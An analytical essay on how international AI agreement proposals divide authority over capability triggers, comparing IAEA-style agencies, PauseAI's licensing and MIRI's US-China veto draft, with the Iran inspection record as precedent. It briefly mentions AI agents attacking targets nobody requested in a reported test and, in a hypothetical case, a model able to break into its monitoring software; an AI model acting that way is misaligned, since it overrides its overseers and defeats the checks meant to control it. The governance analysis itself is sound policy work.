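# How published international AI agreement proposals assign authority over capability triggers

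## Capability triggers and the decisions they require

A capability trigger is a level of AI ability, or a kind of dangerous behaviour, that sets off an agreed restriction once somebody finds it in a system. In the strictest proposals, the restriction is a halt to training, the computation through which a model acquires its abilities. One much-discussed trigger is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another is the ability to carry out AI research without human help. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published a series of proposals for international agreements on advanced AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed them in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found many in which test results determine whether a developer may go on building a model or release it.

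For a capability trigger to work, someone has to set the limit, test systems against it, declare that a system has reached it, order the developer to stop, and hear complaints from governments or companies that dispute the declaration. The proposals assign these jobs to very different bodies, and some leave one or more of them unassigned.

### Compute thresholds and evaluations

Most of the proposals start with computation and address capability later. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, and it serves as a measurable proxy for the model's capabilities. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication in the number format computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it)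 times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The limits on training compute that Scholefield and colleagues collected span a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ FLOP in a treaty text by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. Tolga Bilge's limit is 10²³, and that of Robert Trager and colleagues is 10²⁴. The example model exceeds all of these except PauseAI's. It is also below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act places a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class. Some proposals set more than one threshold. Bilge's would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

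Compute thresholds appeal to treaty designers because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, inspectors can count them before a training run begins, and more training compute has tended to produce more capable models. That last link weakens over time because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the compute that developers use after the main training phase to refine and run a model. A compute threshold therefore needs a body with the authority to interpret and revise it.

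A capability trigger demands more than a compute threshold because someone must examine the model itself, after at least part of its training, and judge what it can do. Many proposals use both, with compute as a first filter to pick out the models worth testing.

The tests are called evaluations, which are structured trials of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, describes the range of evaluations for one danger, expert-level advice on chemical and biological weapons. The ideal experiment, which nobody would run, would give determined amateurs a laboratory and a model, and compare their success in producing and releasing a weapon with that of a control group. Researchers can approximate it with harmless substitutes, such as a pathogen that does not spread among humans but poses similar laboratory problems. They can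 also have a human expert play a future model over chat, learn from the transcripts which steps people fail at, and build quicker tests around those steps. The most common method in 2024, and the cheapest, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, on the reasoning that a model that answers badly is unlikely to be able to advise a weapons-maker.

Because the cheap tests are easier than the real task, a developer or regulator can leave a buffer and act when the results suggest that the dangerous ability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. Whoever chooses the size of that buffer also decides how early the trigger applies. The reliability of such tests is disputed, and the United Kingdom's AI safety institute has said that they cannot yet certify a system as safe.

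### If-then commitments

The practice of tying a restriction to a test result grew out of work with AI companies in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment primer was written by a participant in that work. The practice is usually called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The primer calls X a "tripwire capability". Its main example is a model that could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Such a model may run only where determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it and terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

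Capability triggers were attractive partly for political reasons. People who expected the capabilities soon could sign in the hope of early protection, while those who thought they would never arrive could sign expecting to do little more than some testing.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked major AI companies to lay out if-then commitments, stating the specific safety measures they would take if their models reached specific "red-line" capabilities. These commitments would cover the period until regulation was complete. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable models that showed worrying abilities.

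By then three companies had detailed frameworks. OpenAI's framework at the time required it to stop developing a model rated "critical" in any of four risk categories. Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards lagged behind its models. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but left safeguards to be decided case by case. These frameworks were voluntary, and each company set its own limits, was responsible for the testing, interpreted the results and would have had to stop its own work. A single firm can do all this without specifying who may overrule whom, but in an agreement between states, a government may not want another to hold any of these powers.

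### Five decisions

Trigger authority is the power over five decisions: setting the limit, measuring, finding that the limit has been reached, ordering a halt, and overruling the finding or the order. A finding is an official determination that a system has reached a capability trigger. A halt order requires a training run, or a class of runs, to stop.

A hypothetical case shows how widely an agreement could divide these powers. Suppose an agreement is in force whose drafters spread authority as widely as they could. A developer is forty days into a ninety-day training run when a saved copy of the model proves able to do AI research by itself, from the first idea to the finished experiment. People in the industry think something like this is close. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the United States government to build the capacity to "pace" automated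 AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), their letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating such research.

| Decision | The question to settle | Who decides in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | How much research ability is too much? | A conference of member states, two years earlier |
| Measuring | What can the saved copy do? | The host country's AI safety institute |
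| Finding | Do the test results amount to the trigger? | An international scientific panel |
| Ordering the halt | Must this run stop, or every run like it? | The host government's licensing authority |
| Overruling | Does the finding or the order stand? | An executive council of a few states |

The institute reports its results on day 40. The panel spends three weeks deciding whether the ability shown in the tests is the one the conference had in mind, and issues its finding on day 61. The licensing authority takes ten more days to issue the order. The developer appeals, and the council, which has thirty days to answer, upholds the halt on day 101. If the agreement lets training continue until the last appeal is over, the run finishes on day 90, eleven days before the council rules. If the agreement stops the run as soon as the institute reports, the developer's hardware sits idle for 61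 days, possibly because of a false alarm. The outcome in this case depends less on the opinion of any of the five bodies than on the default rule, which determines what happens to a training run while the deciding body has not decided or cannot agree.

Authority can also shift from one body to another without any amendment to the text. If the conference writes a vague limit, the panel in effect sets it. If the panel's finding binds the licensing authority, the halt order is a formality. An advisory finding leaves the decision to the host government, which may have strong reasons to want the model finished. The safety institute can also deprive everyone else of evidence by testing late or testing little. Giving all five decisions to one body would reduce the delays, but nobody outside that body could correct it.

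### The calls of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of AI companies and a group of governments publicly asked for something close to such an arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because, during a test at OpenAI that summer, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would check and report, while the companies would have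 a large role in setting the limits. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan, but objected to the whole approach. Karpf argued that supervisors inside banks have influence because the government requires them, and that evaluators without that backing would either eventually take jobs at the companies they watch or be outmatched. Amodei's plan meets part of this objection, since he calls on governments to impose the evaluators on Anthropic's competitors. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation.

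On 21 September, twenty-two leaders from twenty states and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This came closer to an international capability trigger than any other statement that month, but it does not specify who would determine that a threshold had been crossed or require states to do anything once they have met.

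Two days later Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that democratic processes and accountable governments had to shape them, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He did not name a body to make them. Amodei asked the same meeting for common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected both a pause and any "new global governance structure", while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, insisted that every country should choose its AI technology for itself. Britain promised to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

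Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, demanded that every country license AI systems before development and again before release, halt the development of self-improving AI, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Each government would hold trigger authority over its own territory, so the plan would not need to settle who may overrule a foreign government's finding. If a country declined to act, other countries would have no means of stopping a training run there beyond closing their markets to the company behind it.

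### Drafts without negotiators

Fuller answers have to come from the published proposals, which vary widely in form. Full draft treaties have articles that set out who votes, on what and by what majority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence, has written one. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented MIRI's plan for an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce bans on large training runs. Institutional sketches describe a body and its tasks without treaty language. They include inspection agencies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, joint laboratories modelled on the particle physics centre CERN, and the network of national safety institutes with power to pause development that Scholefield and colleagues recommend.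 Campaign proposals, such as PauseAI's, start with the demand and usually say less about how institutions would carry it out.

An omission matters more in a draft treaty than in a short sketch. If a draft treaty lacks an article on who may reverse a finding, a reluctant government could use that gap at once. The same omission in a sketch may only mean that the proposal is at an early stage.

No state appears to have adopted any of these texts. On 21 September 2026, the leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian initiative were still asking others to explore creating an institution, and the United States opposed creating one. Governments have concluded other AI instruments, including the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, but Scholefield and colleagues list the convention among efforts that many researchers consider insufficient because many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments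 or broad principles.

A draft treaty that no government has negotiated is good evidence of how its authors would distribute power and whether its provisions work together. A reader can apply its articles to the ninety-day training run and see where the process stalls. But the draft is poor evidence of what states would accept. When researchers write a veto for the United States and China into a treaty, they are guessing what would persuade the two governments to sign, without having negotiated with either.

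Negotiators also supply much of the detail that makes a rule usable. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* notes that arms treaties draw on hundreds of technical experts on each side, who work out the numbers and types of missiles and the timetables for removing them, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate. Its author expects AI diplomacy to look more like the Cuban missile crisis. If so, governments would have little time to fix the draft they chose, and an agreement could take effect without an article on appeals because the draft lacked one.

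## The case for an international inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors into nuclear power plants and research reactors to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Advocates of an international AI regulator have cited the agency as a model since at least 2023. Governments negotiated its procedures and have used them for decades, but have done neither with the AI proposals. The agency's long dispute with Iran is the best evidence of what those procedures can achieve and how long they take.

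### From inspection to finding

A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. The agency's analysts compare the declaration with what inspectors collect on site and with outside information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. They draw a conclusion about each country roughly once a year, according to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026).

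When inspectors believe that a country has broken its agreement, they report to the Director General, the head of the agency's staff, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states then vote on whether the country is in non-compliance. The decision requires a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. No state has a veto, but as Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the agency's Statute guarantees seats to the ten nations that the previous Board judges most advanced in nuclear technology.

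After a finding, the Board calls on the country to correct the problem and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

In this system, states set the limits by treaty, agency staff take the measurements, and the Board makes the finding. Nobody at the agency can order a halt. The Board can demand urgent steps that inspectors need for their checks, even during a dispute, but a country that defies it can keep enriching uranium until other governments make it stop. An accused government can argue its case before the Board but cannot appeal the finding. The IAEA's standard agreement allows most disputes to go to an arbitration tribunal, but not disputes over Board findings of this sort.

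### The Iran file

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group disclosed two secret nuclear sites in Iran. Inspectors visited the following year, and in November 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had been breaching its safeguards agreement for a long time. The Board deplored the breaches but delayed a formal finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran. It voted on it only after the talks broke down and Iran resumed converting uranium.

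| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance (no report to the Security Council yet) | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | The Director General must report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is again in non-compliance, over undeclared material and sites | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must account for its enriched uranium and its bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |

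Russia and China abstained when the Board voted on its finding in September 2005, and Venezuela cast the only vote against. In February 2006 Russia and China both supported reporting Iran to the Security Council. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment, and it imposed sanctions in December. The Board made its finding three years after the sites were disclosed, and the sanctions followed fifteen months later.

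The pressure eventually led to negotiations, as Wasil recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024). Iran agreed to cut back its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which badly weakened the deal.

The second finding followed a report by a later Director General, Rafael Grossi, on nuclear material and activities that Iran had never declared. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. In November the Board was still asking what had happened to the enriched uranium.

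When the UN Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, it allowed any participant to trigger the return of UN sanctions by complaining that Iran was in serious breach. The sanctions would take effect after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies on the Council could not veto them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the move unlawful.

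### What inspectors could offer

The votes on Iran are the best argument for a standing agency. The June 2025 finding was adopted even though Russia and China opposed it. Either could have vetoed it in the Security Council. A board that decides by majority can formally find that a great power's partner has broken the rules. Governments that want to respond can then act on an official finding without asking others to trust their intelligence services.

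Inspectors can also help the governments they inspect. If the American AI safety institute tests an American model and reports that it falls short of the trigger, Chinese officials have little reason to believe it. American officials would be just as doubtful of a Chinese institute. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes that to settle such doubts an international body would need access to the largest data centres and the systems in them, as well as credibility earned through a multinational staff and strict professional norms. Brundage expects governments to agree on some minimum rules because hardly anyone wants AI to escape control or to make biological weapons easy to build. If everyone with very large amounts of computing power passed an audit against those rules, nobody would have to abandon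 basic precautions to keep up with rivals.

An agency could also pool scarce expertise. Few countries can afford a team able to test the most advanced models, and Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could monitor companies on behalf of governments that ask for it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes copying the double mandate of the IAEA, which has 178 members and both polices nuclear technology and spreads it for peaceful uses. Offering access to AI would give countries without AI companies of their own a reason to join.

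In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Two months later, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be ones that outsiders are able to verify and audit. If they are right, that removes a large obstacle to measurement, but an agency's founders would still have to decide who has the authority to issue a finding based on an auditor's report.

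### Agencies that would judge models

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) was an early and influential proposal for an international inspection agency. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems.

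That would give the agency more direct power than the IAEA, which cannot restrict anything by itself. But the three founders did not say who would set the threshold, and they did not mention stopping a training run. They separately suggested a limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, backed by the new organisation. They also wanted the public to decide the outer limits for AI democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman's speech to the Security Council three years later was no more specific on that point.

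The campaign group PauseAI (2024) goes much further, proposing that all UN member states sign a treaty creating an international agency. Developers would need the agency's approval before starting a large training run and again before deploying the model. Approval for deployment would involve evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers could train general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

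This kind of licence reverses the default rule of the nuclear system. Iran could keep running its centrifuges while the Board deliberated, whereas a developer under PauseAI's treaty would have to wait for approval. The agency would make its finding and enforce it in a single act, by refusing approval. This is the strongest of the five designs for anyone who mainly fears that governments will act too late.

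It also gives the agency a heavy workload. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters as an example of the model size at which a training run would need approval. Training a model that small on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the proposal's own 10²⁵ limit, so officials could spend much of their time reviewing harmless university projects. PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change as AI improves but does not say who would change it. It also wants oversight during training runs but does not say whether the overseers could withdraw an approval partway through, so in the ninety-day run described earlier, the agency would have had full control on day 0 but an uncertain role by day 40.

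### Agencies that would judge governments

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible institutions. The one closest to the IAEA is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Countries might only report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or monitoring might extend to inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues warned that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it would be to get countries to agree to it.

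The "perhaps" matters because Ho and colleagues count issuing certificates and licences as part of monitoring. An organisation that could refuse a licence could prevent a training run, while one that only set standards would depend on governments to apply them. Ho and colleagues also recognised that setting international standards is slow and suggested that the organisation work with faster expert bodies, in which case the experts might set the limit in practice.

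Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would develop standards with national regulators and certify countries, not individual models. To be certified, a government would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues expect this arrangement to reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors will take their laboratories' secrets, and to let regulators respond quickly when a company breaks the rules.

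Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products whose supply chains ran through uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of international safety standards. Trager and colleagues would go further and let the organisation require such trade rules as a condition of certification. Punishment would then be the default, whereas states usually have to muster the will to punish an offender and are each tempted to leave the job to others.

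This arrangement suits slow problems better than fast ones. If the host country's regulator ignored a worrying test on day 40 of a training run, the organisation could review the regulator and threaten to revoke its certificate, but the model would probably be finished by then. The threat therefore has to make the regulator careful in advance. It would work least well on a country whose AI products everyone else wants to buy.

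Belfield's proposed International AI Agency is closer to the IAEA. It would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually send inspectors into the largest data centres. National regulators would still make decisions about individual training runs. They would assess the risks of runs above roughly 10²⁶ FLOP and might eventually require prior approval for them. Governments would agree at AI summits on which capabilities are dangerous, and AI safety institutes would do the early testing. Belfield expects inspections to come last, since the IAEA took about thirteen years to settle its model inspection agreement.

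Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed to comply with the agency's safeguards. Countries could not avoid this sanction by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years. In Belfield's summary, the agency certifies national regimes. In the detailed account, though, the agency shapes the safeguards and helps with monitoring, but no named body makes the declaration of compliance on which the sanction depends.

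Hardware might one day do part of the enforcement, though engineers would need years to develop it. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed electronic certificate, and others that begin a large training run only after several parties have approved it, an arrangement "akin to distributing a veto". If those parties deadlocked, the run would not start.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who measures | Who makes the finding | Who can order a halt |
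|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated | Agency | Agency, by implication | Agency can restrict deployment |
| PauseAI | Treaty for compute; not stated for dangerous capabilities | Agency and independent testers | Agency | Agency, by refusing approval |
| Ho and colleagues | Agency, through standards | Perhaps the agency | Perhaps the agency, through certificates or licences | Nobody, unless the agency issues licences |
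| Trager and colleagues | Agency with national regulators | National regulators check companies; agency checks countries | Agency, but only about countries | National regulators |
| Belfield | Governments, with safeguards from the agency | Safety institutes, later also the agency | National regulators for training runs; unclear for countries | National regulators |

The proposals from OpenAI, PauseAI and Belfield describe no way to appeal the agency's decisions. The IAEA's founders and their successors at least decided this question, by excluding Board findings from arbitration.

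### What inspectors can count

Much of the argument over these agencies concerns what inspectors can physically detect. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, it has uses everywhere, and open-source models spread freely. The paper praises the IAEA's record but argues that its methods would not work for AI. It prefers a body like the UN's climate panel, which assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections.

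Belfield answers that even if a finished model is intangible, the largest training runs need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and chips from a handful of firms. Equipment on the nuclear export control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Brundage also considers chips easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains. Belfield's reply works for large training runs, but Belfield acknowledges that it would be much weaker if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computation or on scattered machines.

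More fundamentally, a chip count does not show what a model can do. Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that IAEA analysts use and discussed three at length. The most feasible is a database of open sources. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check, and independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. The next most feasible is voluntary reporting, in which companies would publish more than the law requires, such as red-teaming results. The least feasible for now is an inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that the IAEA requires. No existing body has the power to demand such an inventory.

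None of the three is a power to judge capability. Red-teaming results come closest, but under Krawec's scheme the developer would choose what to publish. The nuclear inventory works because inspectors can compare the material a facility has declared with what they measure, and a gap suggests that some is missing. The IAEA also has fixed figures for how much material matters, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors could do something similar with chips and the hours they have run, which would work well for a compute threshold. But for an ability such as carrying out AI research, there is no declared stock to check and no agreed figure for how much is too much. An AI agency would therefore need a power that IAEA inspectors never had to exercise, and its founders could not copy the rules for it from the IAEA.

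### What Iran says about enforcement

Wasil doubts the IAEA model for political reasons. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do before governments founded the IAEA, but experts still disagree about whether and when AI could cause a comparable disaster. Belfield hopes that evaluations will settle some of this disagreement by producing evidence about particular AI models. But evidence may not be enough, since the United States still opposed any new global body in September 2026.

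Even when states agree on the danger, an agency depends on powerful states to act on its findings. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal is Wasil's main example of how a change of government in one country can undo years of work. Wasil still values the trusted information inspectors provide and thinks an AI agreement only needs to last long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely.

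Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but thinks Iran exposed the limits of that model. The IAEA had access and credibility, and hardly anyone disputed its main conclusions about Iran, but Iran was still bombed. Inspectors can establish how much uranium a country has enriched, but they have more difficulty learning whether its leaders have decided to build a weapon. Similarly, an AI inspectorate might track the ten largest data centres but miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

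The IAEA had no power to prevent the war, so it would be unfair to blame the agency for it. Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal, which relied on IAEA inspectors, had survived. Israel attacked a day after the June 2025 finding, and that timing is uncomfortable, but nothing shows that the vote caused the attack, which Israel must have prepared well beforehand. Still, when an agency can declare a breach but cannot order a remedy, each government chooses its own response, and some will choose force.

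Speed is the more serious problem for AI. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy if inspectors saw something wrong. Brundage thinks that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, though others could take months, and hopes that trustworthy AI auditors will help inspectors keep up. The IAEA's Board normally meets five times a year, and a ninety-day training run could begin and end between its November and March sessions, which are more than three months apart. The Board can hold special sessions, as it did in February 2006, but an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would probably also need an official with the authority to suspend a training run until the Board met. The IAEA's Director General has no comparable power over a nuclear plant.

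The Iran record is also a poor guide to how an agency would treat the countries that matter most in AI. The IAEA's Board has found six countries in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None is a permanent member of the Security Council, and the five permanent members accept inspections only at sites they have volunteered. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, and such an agency would have no inspectors in China. MIRI's draft includes both countries but lets either one veto the technical staff's decisions.

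## The case for a technical body under a United States and China veto

The IAEA's Board can rule against a powerful country's ally by majority vote, but it cannot shut anything down. Under MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, technical staff could order a training run to stop, and either the United States or China could cancel the order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft's fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons and historical precedents for them. It proposes a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The draft is detailed enough for a reader to follow a single training run through it and see who would prevail in a dispute over stopping it.

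### Two governments and a technical staff

Under Article III, the countries that join form a coalition with an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the head of the technical staff and approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. The Technical Body tracks chips, tests models and polices the limits on research, but each Council member can veto its decisions.

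The Council can adopt a proposal only if both the United States and China support it, while the technical body's decisions stand unless one of them objects. The technical body's rule matters more for capability triggers, because that body holds the power to stop a training run.

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, serves a four-year term and can serve a second. The Council must agree to dismiss the Director-General, so one government cannot do it alone. But one government can refuse to agree on a successor, and the draft has no provision for an acting head. It could also hold up the budget, which the Council's members fund and must adopt together.

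A vacancy would be serious because the Director-General personally holds the draft's emergency powers. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

Other countries have little say. The Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they cannot vote, and amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them. Every member does have a representative in the division of the technical body that decides which AI research to ban. The draft includes no voting rule for that division, and the United States and China can also veto its decisions.

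### Where a capability trigger applies

The draft relies mostly on fixed limits on computation. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. Developers need no permission below 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

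To make secret training impractical, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. One reader of the draft calculated that 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to reproduce the largest training runs of the time, and suggested a limit of about 64 chips. But the draft's ban starts at much smaller training runs, the smallest of which 16 chips could complete in about two years.

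Capability matters for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before such a run, the host country must give the technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse approval or demand changes.

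Once training has begun, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If its monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. Because the staff who monitor the model also make the finding and issue the halt order, the delays between agencies in the ninety-day example would not occur. But the draft does not define "worrisome", set a test for restarting a run, or give developers a right of appeal, and it leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex.

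Under Article XIII, the technical body may test any finished model trained within the limits, and it uses the results to judge whether the limits need to change. For instance, if models trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP began to show dangerous abilities, it could propose lowering the ban's threshold to 10²³ FLOP, but either government could veto that change.

The technical body may give member countries a summary of the test results, but Article X requires it to pass on everything it receives or generates to the United States and China.

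The pause power covers only training. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft lets owners keep running them. Scher and colleagues thought then that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, and they warned that controls would have to be more intrusive once it did. That assumption has looked weaker since July 2026, when AI company employees warned about automated AI research. The technical body could limit how chips operate or require owners to switch off chips whose use it cannot verify, but it has no express power to withdraw an existing model because of what the model can do.

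### A run of 5 × 10²² FLOP

Suppose a company in Texas plans a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP on 100 H100 chips in a monitored facility. That is roughly enough compute to train a model with 4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, the run will take just under six days. The American and Chinese inspectors both approve the run. After three days, the technical body tests a checkpoint, finds that the model can break into the software that monitors it, and orders a pause.

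Such an ability would be surprising in so small a model. Scher and colleagues describe models trained with about 10²² FLOP as apparently innocuous so far. But better methods have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If the research ban failed to stop this progress, three years of it would make the Texas run equivalent to a run of about 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the older methods, which is above the training ban's threshold.

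The United States can veto the pause. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and a pause order is such a decision. China could argue that the veto doesn't cover pause orders, because the clause on exemptions for safe uses of AI expressly mentions the veto and the pause clause does not. It could also cite a line in Article III that refers to a veto over "recommendations". These arguments are weak because the general rule has no stated exceptions. The notes on Article III also state that any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

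The emergency rule does not protect the pause either, because it covers changes to thresholds, cluster sizes and research boundaries, not orders to stop a single run. The Director-General could instead use the rule to lower the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. The run has used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the third day, so this would immediately make it illegal. But it would also stop every other run in the monitored band, including harmless ones in China.

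The draft does not make clear whether the United States could veto that cut immediately. Emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and the draft mentions the veto only for the period afterwards, which suggests that they cannot be vetoed before then. That is the more natural reading, since a thirty-day guarantee would offer little protection if one government could end it on the first day. But no clause suspends the general veto, so American officials could claim the right to use it immediately. Even if the cut stayed in force for thirty days, it would then lapse unless the United States consented. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue it on day 31.

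Later versions do not settle the matter. In MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, emergency changes last "up to thirty days" before they need the Council's approval, and the veto and the pause power are unchanged. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the conference version in July. It keeps the same thresholds and account of the Council, and refers readers to the 2025 paper for the articles. It also cites a new public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

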